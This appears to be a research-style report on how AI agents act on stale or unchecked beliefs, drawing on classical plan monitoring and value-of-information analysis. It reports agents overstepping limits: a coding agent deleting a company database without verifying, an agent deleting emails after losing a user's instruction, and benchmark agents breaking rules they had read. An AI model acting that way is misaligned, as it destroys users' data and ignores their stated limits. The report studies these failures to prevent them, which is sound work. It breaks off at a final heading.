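# When an Acting Agent Should Recheck Its Assumptions About a Changing World

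## How an agent's picture of the world goes out of date

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. Some tasks take hours, and other people and programs keep changing the same files, accounts and servers in the meantime. The agent may therefore act on facts it observed earlier that are no longer true. Researchers in automated planning, decision theory and databases have worked on versions of this problem for decades, and language-model agents have now made it common.

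Suppose an agent's job is to cut a company's cloud bill. At 10:00 it lists the company's storage volumes (virtual disks that servers can attach and detach) and finds one with no users. It works on other things until 11:00, when it is about to delete the volume. Whether the deletion is harmless depends on the volume's state at 11:00, but the agent has only the listing from 10:00.

### Observing, deciding, acting

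Most such agents run the same loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A surrounding program assembles a prompt from instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and return the output". The model cannot run anything itself, so the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final reply. Listing the volumes and deleting one are both tool calls, so looking and acting use steps from the same supply.

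Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so that the provider can reuse earlier computation and the run costs less. Codex does this where it can, even when a setting changes partway through. If the user changes the agent's permissions, Codex adds a new message at the end and leaves the earlier one in place. The 10:00 listing is therefore still in the prompt at 11:00, unchanged, with an hour of other material after it.

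A survey of agent errors, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), models the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a true state *s*, which the agent cannot observe directly. An action *a* moves the environment to a new state with some probability. For example, a command to turn off the lights might work 90% of the time and do nothing the other 10% because of a network fault. The agent then receives an observation *o* = *Z*(*s*, *a*), which depends on its action as well as the state. An agent that spends an hour editing configuration files therefore observes only those files, and the volume can change during that hour without leaving a trace in the transcript.

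In the textbook treatment of such a process, the agent also keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it at every step, so its confidence in "no users" can fall over time. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that language-model agents lack this component. They instead have a growing text log, in which a line from 10:00 looks just as certain at 11:00.

### Where the agent keeps its beliefs

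From here on, a belief means anything the agent takes to be true of the world, wherever the agent stores it. Most beliefs start out in the transcript, which has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can handle in one call. When a long task overruns the window, the program compacts the transcript, which means that it has a model write a summary, discards the transcript and continues from the summary. This can happen many times in one task. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI's GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average.

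A summary might turn "10:00, volume listing, attached to: none" into "the volume is unused", losing the time of the observation. A lighter method, which Anthropic describes for its Claude models, deletes old tool results that the agent could fetch again but keeps the record of each call. The agent can then see that it listed the volumes, but not what the listing contained.

Other beliefs persist after the session ends. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model read and write files in a directory through tool calls, and a built-in instruction tells it to view that directory first. Tomorrow's session may therefore start by reading the note "volume unused, delete next", which may no longer be true. The documentation recommends deleting memory files that have not been accessed for a long time, but this would not remove a false note that every session reads. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,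 also loads instruction files and the model's own earlier notes at the start of each session. Anthropic advises users to periodically review the instruction files and remove outdated content, or to run an audit command that looks for problems such as references to files that do not exist.

None of these stores updates automatically when the thing it describes changes. A note about the volume, for example, changes only when somebody rewrites it. Even a newer observation may leave the old one in place. *STALE* (2026) describes a case in which a user had lived in Seattle and then settled in Austin. The memory system, LightMem, linked an Austin entry to the Seattle one, but the Seattle entry could still be retrieved. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) treats the history of earlier sessions as something an agent may need to validate again before acting.

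An agent can correct an outdated belief by reasoning over its history only if the history contains evidence of the change. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on moving files while the locks on those files changed, so the agent had to work out the current locks from its history. Reasoning written at the moment of action accounted for most of the reduction in commands that violated a lock. Earlier notes helped an agent that did no fresh reasoning, but when a later event made a note wrong, that agent responded little to the event. In the volume example, unlike in this experiment, the history contains no evidence of the change, so the agent has to recheck, which means observing again a fact it already has a belief about, before relying on it.

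### Which changes matter

A stale belief is one that was true when the agent formed it and has since become false. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) uses *b*(*t*) for the value the agent has stored at step *t* and *g*(*t*) for the true value at that step. In this notation, a belief formed at step *t*₀ and kept since then is stale at *t* if *b*(*t*) = *g*(*t*₀) but *b*(*t*) ≠ *g*(*t*).

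A stale belief does harm only if the change makes a precondition false. A precondition is a fact that must hold at the moment of an action for the action to work or be permissible. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which calls preconditions "premises", gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and then waits for a person to approve it. Several changes during the wait could put the agent's record out of date. If the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to £90, the refund is still fine. If the limit falls to £50 or another worker pays the refund first, the agent must not go ahead.

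Who made the change also matters. If the agent itself attached the volume to a server at 10:30, its transcript contains the command, and a careful model can work out that "no users" is no longer true, but the transcript has no record of the change if a colleague made it. Planning researchers call a change that the agent did not cause an exogenous event; this report calls it an outside change. Song and Cai similarly distinguish facts that change through the agent's own actions from facts that can change independently of them, and point out that the history of actions may reveal little about the second group.

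An agent's picture of the world can go out of date within seconds. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) deals with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a window can pop up while the model is still reasoning. An action is stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is invalid on the screen where it lands. This can happen even after a last-minute recheck, since the screen can change between the check and the action. An action that was wrong from the start is not stale by this definition. The distinction matters because many apparent cases of staleness turn out to be something else.

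### Four faults that look alike

Suppose the company finds at 11:05 that the agent wrongly deleted the volume. The log shows one successful delete command. Any of four sequences of events could have led to it.

| Fault | What happened before 11:00 | What a fresh look at the volume would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale belief | The volume had no users at 10:00. At 10:40 a colleague attached it to a database server. | The database server, so the agent can stop. |
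| Unchecked or never-true belief | The agent never listed the users. It guessed from the name "test-tmp" that there were none. | The real users, provided the agent looks at all. |
| Lost instruction | At 9:50 the user wrote "delete nothing until I confirm". A compaction at 10:30 left that out. | No users. This is correct, and the deletion goes ahead. |
| Ignored rule | The agent read that the volume's owner must approve any deletion, noted this down, and had no approval. | No users. The agent already had the fact it needed to stop. |

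Rechecking is meant to catch beliefs that have gone out of date, but it can miss beliefs that the agent never checked at all. *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, an article in the magazine Computing, describes such a case. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit an obstacle during a routine job for the company PocketOS and deleted a storage volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, the copy of the system used for testing, and added "I didn't verify." (A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, though here it fits what happened.) Checking first would have helped, but a rule such as "look again if the last observation is more than ten minutes old" would never have triggered a check, because there was no last observation. To catch this kind of error, an agent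 has to know which of its beliefs came from observation and which from guessing.

An agent can end up acting on unchecked assumptions in several ways. *HINTBench* (2026), a set of risky agent runs, includes one in which the agent never checks whether a payment went through and continues with steps that depend on it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent notices that its last action had no effect or proceeds as though it had worked. An agent's own notes can also make it less likely to check. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fisac and colleagues had Claude models do minor coding chores for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation, and let the models write notes about these sessions. They then loaded the notes into new sessions with high-stakes tasks, where asking the user or running an optional check would have revealed a problem. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without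 asking or checking in under 1% of episodes when they had no notes. With notes, the rate was 66 to 81% for Sonnet and 35 to 58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. The notes suppressed even checks that the models could have run without asking the user.

An agent that has lost an instruction cannot recover it by rechecking the systems it is working on. Simon Willison quotes the AI researcher Summer Yue, who had told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and take no action until told to. The inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. The instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30,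 the summary had left out the instruction.

Estimates of how often summaries lose instructions vary a lot. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, which mostly placed a single instruction at the start of a very long history, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Salle and colleagues found that, in real coding sessions, 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of exclusions, meaning things the agent should not do or touch. Their explanation is that an agent can recover the requirements from the files it has written, while a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. Likewise, the volume has no record of what the user wrote at 9:50. Asking the user again would work, but an agent that has lost the instruction has no particular reason to ask.

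Even when Wang and colleagues restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The agent had the rule in its context, so this is the fourth fault. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this fault in *Unfinished-Bench*, using 97 simulated workplace scenarios where the agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule. The researchers told the agents to see the task through and sent them back to work when they stopped early. Twelve open models broke rules from internal documents in 43.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% when the user stated the same rule. Ignorance of the rule explains almost none of the document-rule violations. In 98.3% of them, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool, and in 87 of 98 violations that a judge model examined, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

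Two other benchmarks provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which has agents arrange care for patients, agents read the guide on consent in 76% of runs and still often broke it. In *SEAM* (2026), some bookings come with a budget stated by the user, and agents frequently exceeded it even though they named the limit in their final message. Some of those agents may have mistakenly thought the budget was negotiable. Either way, they would have learned nothing new from another observation.

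### Too few checks and too many

Checking can therefore fix only stale and unchecked beliefs, and an agent cannot check everything before every action. Each check takes time, money and a step that could have gone to the task. Song and Cai measured this tradeoff with GPT-4o mini in simulated environments where each check used one of a fixed number of steps. Their system chose what to check by scoring each belief on its importance to the task, its link to the next action, the time since the last check, and the model's reported uncertainty. In an environment of interdependent tools, removing the uncertainty score raised the share of beliefs that were correct at the end from 43.1% to 48.8%, but lowered the task completion rate from 20.5% to 8.2%.

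GPT-4o mini is a weak model by current standards and the worlds were artificial, so the size of that drop may not carry over to other agents. Higher accuracy also didn't always come with lower task success. In the two environments built around locations and routes, the policy that scored beliefs only on their importance and their link to the next action had the highest accuracy and the highest task success.

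## Which facts a plan depends on

Song and Cai's system chose which beliefs to check partly by how closely each was linked to the next action. This only works if the agent knows which facts the action relies on. Classical planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a given starting state to a goal, can work this out exactly because engineers write down the preconditions and effects of every action in advance. Language-model agents usually have no such descriptions and must get this information another way.

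### Triangle tables

In the early 1970s the Stanford Research Institute had a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS made its plans, and another called PLANEX supervised the robot while it carried them out. Describing a typical state of the robot's seven rooms took about 160 logical statements, and STRIPS took about two minutes to find a four-action plan, so making a new plan after every step was too slow. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a format for storing each plan, called a triangle table, that let PLANEX test whether the rest of the plan would still work.

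Take the storage volume again. Suppose the agent wants to keep the volume's data but stop paying for the volume. At 10:00, having seen that the volume has no users, it plans to take a snapshot (a copy of the contents at one moment) at 10:30, copy the snapshot to a cheap archive at 10:45 and delete the volume at 11:00. The triangle table for this plan is:

| | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 |
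|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: take snapshot | volume exists* | | | |
| Step 2: copy to archive | archive has space* | snapshot exists* | | |
| Step 3: delete volume | volume exists*, volume has no users* | snapshot exists | archive copy exists* | |
| Goal | | snapshot exists | archive copy exists* | volume is gone* |

Each row lists facts that should hold just before that row's step, and the columns show where those facts came from. An asterisk marks a fact that the step (or the goal) needs. "Snapshot exists" has no asterisk in the deletion row because the deletion needs only the archive copy.

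The facts that must be true now for steps 2 and 3 to work are the starred ones in the first two columns of row 2 and the rows below it. They are that the archive has space, the snapshot exists, the volume exists and the volume has no users. "Archive copy exists" is outside this rectangle because step 2 will make it true. Fikes and colleagues call the rectangle kernel 2. In general, kernel *i* consists of row *i* and the rows below it, in the columns for the starting state and the steps before *i*. If all its starred facts are true, the plan will work from step *i* onwards, as long as the actions have their described effects and nothing else changes.

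After each action, PLANEX starts at the goal row and works backwards until it finds a kernel whose starred facts are all true. It then carries out the step on that row. An agent that did this after taking the snapshot would normally find that kernel 2 is true and go on to the copy. If a backup job had already archived the volume, kernel 3 would be true and the agent would skip the copy. If the copy failed silently, kernel 3 would be false and kernel 2 still true, so the agent would copy again. If a colleague attaches the volume to a database server at 10:40, kernels 1, 2 and 3 all become false, because each contains "volume has no users". The goal is not met either, so no kernel is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan.

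PLANEX first tests the part of the table that belongs to the most kernels not yet ruled out, so a single false fact can eliminate several kernels at once. Fikes and colleagues suspected that no other order needs fewer tests on average, but they had no proof.

They also replaced the names of particular objects with variables wherever the plan allowed it. In one imagined example, the robot plans to push a box under a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. The robot can use that one, because the plan only requires some box under the window. Similarly, the deletion requires some complete archive copy of the volume, whether or not the agent made it. An agent that monitors a more specific fact than the plan requires will raise alarms over harmless changes.

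The table identifies the facts a plan depends on, but the agent still has to observe them again. PLANEX tests the starred facts against its stored model of the world. If that model still contains "no users" from 10:00, the kernel comes out true even if someone has started using the volume since then.

### How long each fact needs watching

Later planners store the same dependencies as causal links. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2024) defines a causal link as a triple ⟨*a*ₚ, *f*, *a*꜀⟩, in which the producer *a*ₚ makes the fact *f* true and the consumer *a*꜀ needs *f* as a precondition. One link in the volume plan is ⟨copy, archive copy exists, delete⟩. Planners can treat the starting state as a dummy first step and the goal as a dummy last step, which gives links such as ⟨start, volume has no users, delete⟩.

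A change to a link's fact matters only from the moment the producer establishes the fact until the consumer has used it. The agent needs to watch "Volume has no users" from 10:00 to 11:00, but "Snapshot exists" only from 10:30 until the copy is complete. If someone removes the snapshot at 10:40, the agent has to take another, but if they remove it at 10:55, after the copy is complete, the agent can carry on. The agent needs to watch "Archive copy exists" from the end of the copy until the end of the task, because both the deletion and the goal require it.

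Reece and Tate (1994), in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*, built a monitor from each causal link in a plan. The monitor becomes active when execution reaches the interval between the step that supplies a fact and the step that needs it, and expires once execution has passed the second step. They monitored the whole interval because an executor that tests preconditions only when a step is about to start may find that a fact became false days earlier. An early warning gives the planner time to arrange a repair. When several steps can supply the same fact, the monitor ignores a wrong value until all of them have run, since a later one may still correct it.

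These monitors need almost no computation, but only because they react to updates in the executor's model of the world and never look for changes themselves. Reece and Tate acknowledge that they work best when sensors update the model often. Dannenhauer and Cox later connected a planner's monitors to the perception system, so that the plan influences which changes the system perceives. Similarly, unless the cloud provider notifies a language-model agent about attachments, the agent has to make repeated tool calls to watch the volume from 10:00 to 11:00.

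O-Plan2, a planner from the University of Edinburgh, used this kind of record to decide whether an unexpected event affected a plan. *Repairing Plans On-the-fly* (Drabble, Dalton and Tate, 1997) demonstrated it on plans for evacuating people from a fictional island by truck and helicopter. The planner keeps one table of the effects of every action and another of the ranges over which later actions need those effects. If a landslide closes a road, the planner looks for ranges that the closure breaks. If no remaining step uses the road, it keeps the plan but records the landslide in case its effects matter later. It also ignores an action's failure to produce an effect that no later step needs. A related system, Optimum-AIV, was used to plan the production of equipment bays for the European rocket Ariane IV, but people repaired the plans themselves.

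SIADEX, a 2005 system that plans how to fight forest fires, also keeps a causal structure of its tasks. According to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014), the planner uses this structure to check that a plan's tasks are consistent with one another, which is harder when their order is only partly fixed. Castillo describes planning and monitoring as separate services within SIADEX. To produce a valid plan, a planner of this type must track which steps rely on which facts, so giving an executor a list of facts to watch takes little extra work.

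### Three scopes of monitoring

An executor can check few or many of the facts its plan depends on. Lascarides, in *Planning and acting in the real world*, distinguishes action monitoring, which checks whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks whether the rest of the plan is feasible. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) adds monitoring of the facts that made the planner prefer this plan to the alternatives.

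Suppose that at 10:00 the agent had considered a single command that moves a volume straight into the archive, but rejected it because the provider didn't offer it in that region. The agent now checks before each step of its three-step plan, at 10:30, 10:45 and 11:00. What it notices depends on the scope:

| Change | Next action only | Whole remaining plan | Reasons for choosing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
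| 10:44: the archive fills up | Noticed at 10:45 | Noticed at 10:45 | Noticed at 10:45 |
| 10:40: a colleague attaches the volume to a server | Noticed at 11:00, after the copy | Noticed at 10:45 | Noticed at 10:45 |
| 10:20: the provider introduces the single command | Never noticed | Never noticed | Noticed at 10:30, so the agent can switch to a one-step plan |

In the second row, the narrow scope still saves the volume, and the only loss is an unnecessary copy. It would be much worse if an intermediate step were irreversible, such as erasing an older backup to make room in the archive, because the agent would not learn until 11:00, after the erasure, that it could not finish the plan.

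The third row describes a change that makes a better plan possible. The change does not make any precondition of the current plan false or any of its steps unnecessary, so even a complete triangle table does not show that the better plan exists. Plan monitoring can detect some improvements, as when the backup job makes the copy unnecessary, but only those that involve facts already in the plan.

Veloso and colleagues had the planning program Prodigy create monitors as it made decisions. Some track the preconditions of the current plan, and others track the conditions that counted against rejected alternatives. In their example, landing a helicopter in Washington would be better, but the weather there is bad, so the planner monitors Washington's weather while it develops another plan. Monitors can also track sets of objects. If a plan requires loading every package in Pittsburgh, a newly arrived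 package adds a step even though nothing about the other packages has changed. An agent told to remove all unused volumes has the same problem when another volume becomes unused at 10:20.

They tested this while Prodigy was still planning, before any execution. In an artificial problem with a chain of up to 30 steps, each step could use either of two resources, but only one was available at the start. Partway through planning, the researchers made the second resource available and also made true the fact that all the steps before the last were meant to establish, so one action was now enough. Prodigy found a plan sooner with monitors, but saved less time when the change came later.

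This is weak evidence for watching rival plans in particular. The last step would also have worked with the original resource, so Prodigy could have reached an equally short plan by cutting steps from the one it had. In a second experiment, the resource the plan relied on disappeared and no action could restore it. Prodigy switched to the other resource when it had monitors, but produced an unworkable plan when it didn't. Veloso and colleagues also ignored differences in the cost of actions, so their planner could compare plans only by length.

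Borrajo and Veloso's results on simulated robot tasks suggest that an executor loses little by watching only the facts in its own plan. Their system looked for facts in the plan's causal links that came true early, for example because another agent handed the robot an object it was about to fetch, and removed the steps that were no longer needed. The comparison system replanned whenever the observed state differed from the expected one, and the five irrelevant objects that the robot discovered after each action counted as differences. The system that watched only its plan's facts was faster overall but needed slightly more actions, such as 24 instead of 23 in one version of a ten-object task.

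Monitoring more facts leads to more checks and more false alarms. *Rationale-Based Monitoring* reports little sensing overhead in its small experiments, but a planner that considers hundreds of alternatives would have to monitor hundreds of reasons for its choices. Some changes also reverse before they matter. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that the agent will not reach for several hours.

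### Recovering preconditions from a model's plan

Borrajo and Veloso describe three things a planner can give an executor: a list of steps, a plan with its dependencies, or a plan with the reasons for choosing it. A language-model agent that writes its plan as "archive the old volume, then delete it" gives only the steps, which is the least informative option. The executor cannot tell that the deletion relies on the 10:00 listing, so it has to replan whenever something looks wrong.

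Classical planners relied on engineers to write down the preconditions for each action. If the engineer forgot "volume has no users", the planner would delete a volume that was still in use. Language-model agents have to work out preconditions while they run, often for tools whose preconditions nobody has written down.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called AMV-Guard that does this. It intercepts each action that would change something and lists the action's preconditions, which the paper calls premises. It then decides whether to check any of them, go ahead or abstain. It has the narrowest of the three scopes because it examines one proposed action at a time, and it would catch the 10:40 attachment at 11:00.

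AMV-Guard distinguishes three groups of memories, each a subset of the one before. A memory is relevant if it relates to the task, action-supporting if it supports a premise of the action, and critical if an error in it would change how much harm the action does. An ordinary memory search returns the relevant ones. For the volume, these might include its size, creation date and last known users, but only the record of users is critical to the deletion.

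Two components propose premises independently. One applies rules based on tool contracts, the published descriptions of what each tool requires. The rules list the contact's phone number and whether cellular service is on for a tool that sends a text message, and the Wi-Fi setting and low-battery mode for a tool that switches Wi-Fi. The other component is a language model that reads the proposed action, the plan so far and the agent's memories. It can propose premises that no contract mentions, but each must refer to a stored memory, an available check or something the action operates on.

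Wang and colleagues used a simulator to test which proposed premises an action's outcome depends on. They first ran the action with all the premises true. Then they made one premise false, ran the same action again, and recorded a dependency if the outcome changed. In the volume example, the action breaks the database server if "no users" is false, but the outcome doesn't change if "created in March" is false.

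Flipping one premise at a time can miss dependencies. If the data survives in both an archive copy and a snapshot, removing either one makes no difference, but deleting the volume after losing both destroys the data. The researchers therefore also flipped premises in pairs when neither had an effect alone. Flipping requires an environment that can be reset, so an agent cannot use it on a real volume. AMV-Guard uses it ahead of time, to score the extraction and to provide training data for a filter that removes proposals repeatedly found to be irrelevant.

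The extraction tests used 160 proposed actions in each of four settings. Recall is the share of critical premises that the system found, and dependency accuracy is how often it correctly labelled the way the action depends on its premises. The last column is the share of actions that did harm after the full system let them through.

| Setting | Recall, contract rules only | Recall, model only | Recall, both | Dependency accuracy, both | Harmful actions, both |
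|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools | 100% | 94.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of tool | 12.6% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Unfamiliar domains | 12.6% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| Unstructured language | 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 61.9% | 10.1% |

The model found premises about as well for unfamiliar tools as for familiar ones. Most of the deterioration on unfamiliar tools came from the contract rules, which found every critical premise for the tools they covered but very few for other tools. On familiar tools, the rules caught premises that the model missed, and adding them reduced the share of harmful actions from 10.8% to zero. Writing contracts for an agent's most-used tools therefore seems worthwhile even when the model's own recall is about 95%.

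In each unfamiliar setting, the share of harmful actions was about twice the share of critical premises that the system missed. One would expect this if each action had about two critical premises and missing either could let a harmful action through. Actions with more critical premises might then be harmful more often, although the tests don't show this directly.

On unstructured language, the system still found 95% of critical premises, but its dependency accuracy fell to 61.9%. An agent that has the right facts can still make mistakes if it misunderstands how they combine. For example, if it treats two interchangeable backups as both essential, it will refuse a safe deletion when one is missing.

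The tests used simulated phone tools and a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A stronger model might find more premises, but plans in real systems may also depend on more of them. The recall figures could also be too high, because flipping can test only the premises on a list, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the list used for scoring may be incomplete. If neither the contract nor the model lists the owner's approval as a premise for deleting the volume, AMV-Guard will not check for it.

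## When a check is worth its cost

An agent that knows a deletion depends on "volume has no users" still has to decide whether to check again before deleting. Checking takes a tool call, and the agent gains from it only if a possible result would change what it does. If it would delete the volume whatever the new listing showed, it gains nothing by checking, however unsure it is. Decision theorists call the expected gain from an observation its value of information. Wang and colleagues, who built AMV-Guard, trace the idea to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

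### The price of finding out late

Craig Boutilier applied this idea to plans in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, starting with a simple route. A driver plans to go from A to C through B, and the road from B to C may close in the meantime. Before leaving B, the driver can pay to find out whether the road is open. A driver who learns of a closure at B takes the best detour from there. One who doesn't check runs into the closure and has to recover from a worse position. The check is therefore worth:

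probability of closure × (value of the best plan from B − value of the plan if the driver discovers the closure on the road)

If the driver could recover just as easily after reaching the closure as before it, the check would be worth nothing, even if closures were common.

Boutilier later tests the approach on a three-step plan that is worth 20 if it succeeds. Each step has one precondition, with a 1% chance of becoming false at each stage. Just before step 3, the agent can switch to an alternative worth 4. If it attempts step 3 when the precondition is false, it ends up with 2, so a warning gains it 2. If the agent knows at the start that step 3's precondition holds, the precondition can become false after step 1 or after step 2, so the probability that it has failed by step 3 is about 0.02. A perfectly accurate check is worth 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, and it costs 0.7. (Counting a third chance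 of failure would raise the value only to 0.06.) The check would be worth its cost only if the chance of failure were above 35%, or if a warning gained more than 35, which is more than the whole plan is worth.

The actual check in this problem is worth even less, because it makes mistakes. On the natural reading of the error rates, it reports a true precondition as false 10% of the time and a false one as true 30% of the time. After a report of "false", the probability that the precondition has failed rises from 2% to about 12%. Continuing is still worth almost 18 on average, compared with 4 for giving up. The agent would continue after either report, so the value of the check is zero.

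Deleting a volume is different because a mistake can cost far more than the plan is worth. If there is a 2% chance that someone has started using the volume, and deleting it would then cost the company £5,000, an accurate check is worth about £100, and the tool call costs a tiny fraction of that.

### Early checks compete with late ones

The agent could also check step 3's precondition earlier, before step 2, when the best alternative plan is worth 8 instead of 4. But the precondition has had only one chance to fail by then, so the check is less likely to find a failure. The value of the early check also depends on whether the agent will check again later. Without a later check, an undetected failure leaves the agent with 2, so the early check is worth 0.01 × (8 − 2) = 0.06. With a later check, the agent would find the failure before step 3 anyway and get 4, so the early check adds only 0.01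 × (8 − 4) = 0.04.

| Perfect check of step 3's precondition | Value as the only check | Value added to the other check |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Before step 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The agent therefore has to compare whole schedules of checks instead of evaluating each check separately and making all those that look worthwhile. The comparison has to include schedules in which the result of one check determines whether to make the next.

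Boutilier treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent acts on its probabilities for the possible states because it can't observe the true one. A policy specifies what to do for each set of these probabilities. Before each step in the monitoring version, the agent chooses which preconditions to check, then decides whether to continue or switch to the best alternative.

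The agent works backwards from the last decision, which is whether to continue with step 3 or give up. Let *q* be the probability that step 3's precondition is false. Continuing is worth 20 − 18*q* and giving up is worth 4, so the agent should give up only if *q* is above about 0.89. Just before that, the agent decides whether to check. For each report the check could return, it works out the new *q* and the value of the better option. It then averages these values over the reports and subtracts the cost of the check. The agent should check if the result is higher than the value of deciding without a check. The same procedure then gives the best decisions for step 2 and step 1.

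This quickly becomes unmanageable. A plan with *n* preconditions has 2ⁿ possible combinations of true and false facts, up to 2ⁿ sets of facts to check, and up to 2ⁿ sets of reports, each of which may call for a different continuation. The three-step problem took about 2 hours 40 minutes on a 550 MHz computer. On another three-step problem, Boutilier stopped the program after 21 hours. Modern computers are much faster, but each additional precondition doubles all three numbers. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that POMDPs in general are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. It also shows that probably no program could apply an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance.

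Boutilier avoids this by solving a separate problem for each precondition, as if it were the only one that could fail. Each problem has only two states, one possible check and two possible reports. While carrying out the plan, the agent checks a precondition if the solution to its problem calls for a check, and abandons the plan if any of the solutions calls for that. The method took 5.78 seconds on the three-step problem and about four hours on a 400-step plan. Across 1,331 combinations of starting probabilities for the three-step problem, the resulting decisions were worth 4.9% less than the optimal ones on average and 16.6% less in the worst case. When every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, all the decisions were optimal.

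The method can go wrong when several preconditions are each a little doubtful, because together they might justify giving up even if none does by itself. A second version reduces the value of completing each step to allow for failures later in the plan. That made little difference on the three-step problem, but on a five-step problem it improved decisions by nearly 11% on average in the range where the choice was closest.

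Only one problem was small enough to allow a comparison with the optimum, so the 5% figure might not carry over to longer plans. Both versions also assume that preconditions fail independently. If a colleague is moving a whole database cluster, several volumes may come into use together, and finding one in use should make the agent more suspicious of the others.

### One belief, three decisions

Boutilier's agent always has another plan to switch to. When a language-model agent is about to delete something, often its only alternative is to abstain, or not act. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with the same belief should proceed, check or abstain depending on the action. In their example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago. It can reasonably use the address unchecked to send routine printed documents, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable,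 and not ship the item if it can't get confirmation.

Suppose the agent believes that a volume has no users, and there is a 10% chance that this belief is wrong. Abstaining costs 1, because the company keeps paying for a volume it may not need. A check costs 0.05 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the volume has users. Let *L* be the loss if the agent acts and the belief is wrong.

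Without a check, proceeding has an expected loss of 0.1*L* and abstaining costs 1. If the agent does check, there are two possible results:

- The check reports no users with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The chance that the belief is wrong falls to 0.01 / 0.82, or 1.2%.
- The check reports users with probability 0.18. The chance that the belief is wrong rises to 0.09 / 0.18, or 50%.

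Over most of the range, the agent should proceed after the first result and abstain after the second. The expected loss from this policy is 0.05 for the check, 0.82 × 0.012*L* for the errors that the check misses, and 0.18 × 1 for abstaining, which comes to about 0.23 + 0.01*L*. This is less than the 0.1*L* from proceeding unchecked if *L* is above 0.23 / 0.09, or about 2.6, and less than the 1 from abstaining unchecked if *L* is below 0.77 / 0.01, or 77. The agent should therefore check if *L* is between about 2.6 and 77, proceed without a check if *L* is lower, and abstain without one if *L* is higher.

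| Action based on "volume has no users" | *L* | Proceed | Check first | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the volume "unused" | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1 | Proceed |
| Pause its nightly backups | 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1 | Check |
| Delete it but keep a snapshot | 40 | 4.00 | 0.63 | 1 | Check |
| Delete it and every copy | 100 | 10.00 | 1.05 | 1 | Abstain |

Labelling the volume does so little harm that the agent should do it even if the check reports users, when the expected loss is only 0.75. In the last row, a report of no users still leaves a 1.2% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 1.2, so the agent should abstain whatever the check reports. In both cases, checking would add 0.05 to the agent's losses without changing what it does.

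The upper limit exists because the check is sometimes wrong. A perfect check that cost less than 0.9 would be worth making however large the loss. Adding a second, equally reliable check with independent errors would raise the limit on the loss from 77 to about 640, if the agent proceeded only when both checks reported no users. Running the same listing command twice might not achieve this, because a fault in the command could affect both runs.

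Sometimes the agent can't be sure that the check itself still works. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) considers a cheap automated test that may have silently broken and a more expensive reviewer that still works. Once the agent is suspicious enough of the cheap test, it should stop using it. In some cases it should then not check at all, because the reviewer costs more than the errors it would catch. Finding out whether the cheap test is broken is worth nothing if the same choice is best either way. These results come from a simplified mathematical model, which Anand and Singh tested only in simulations.

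### Scoring a check by the wrong quantity

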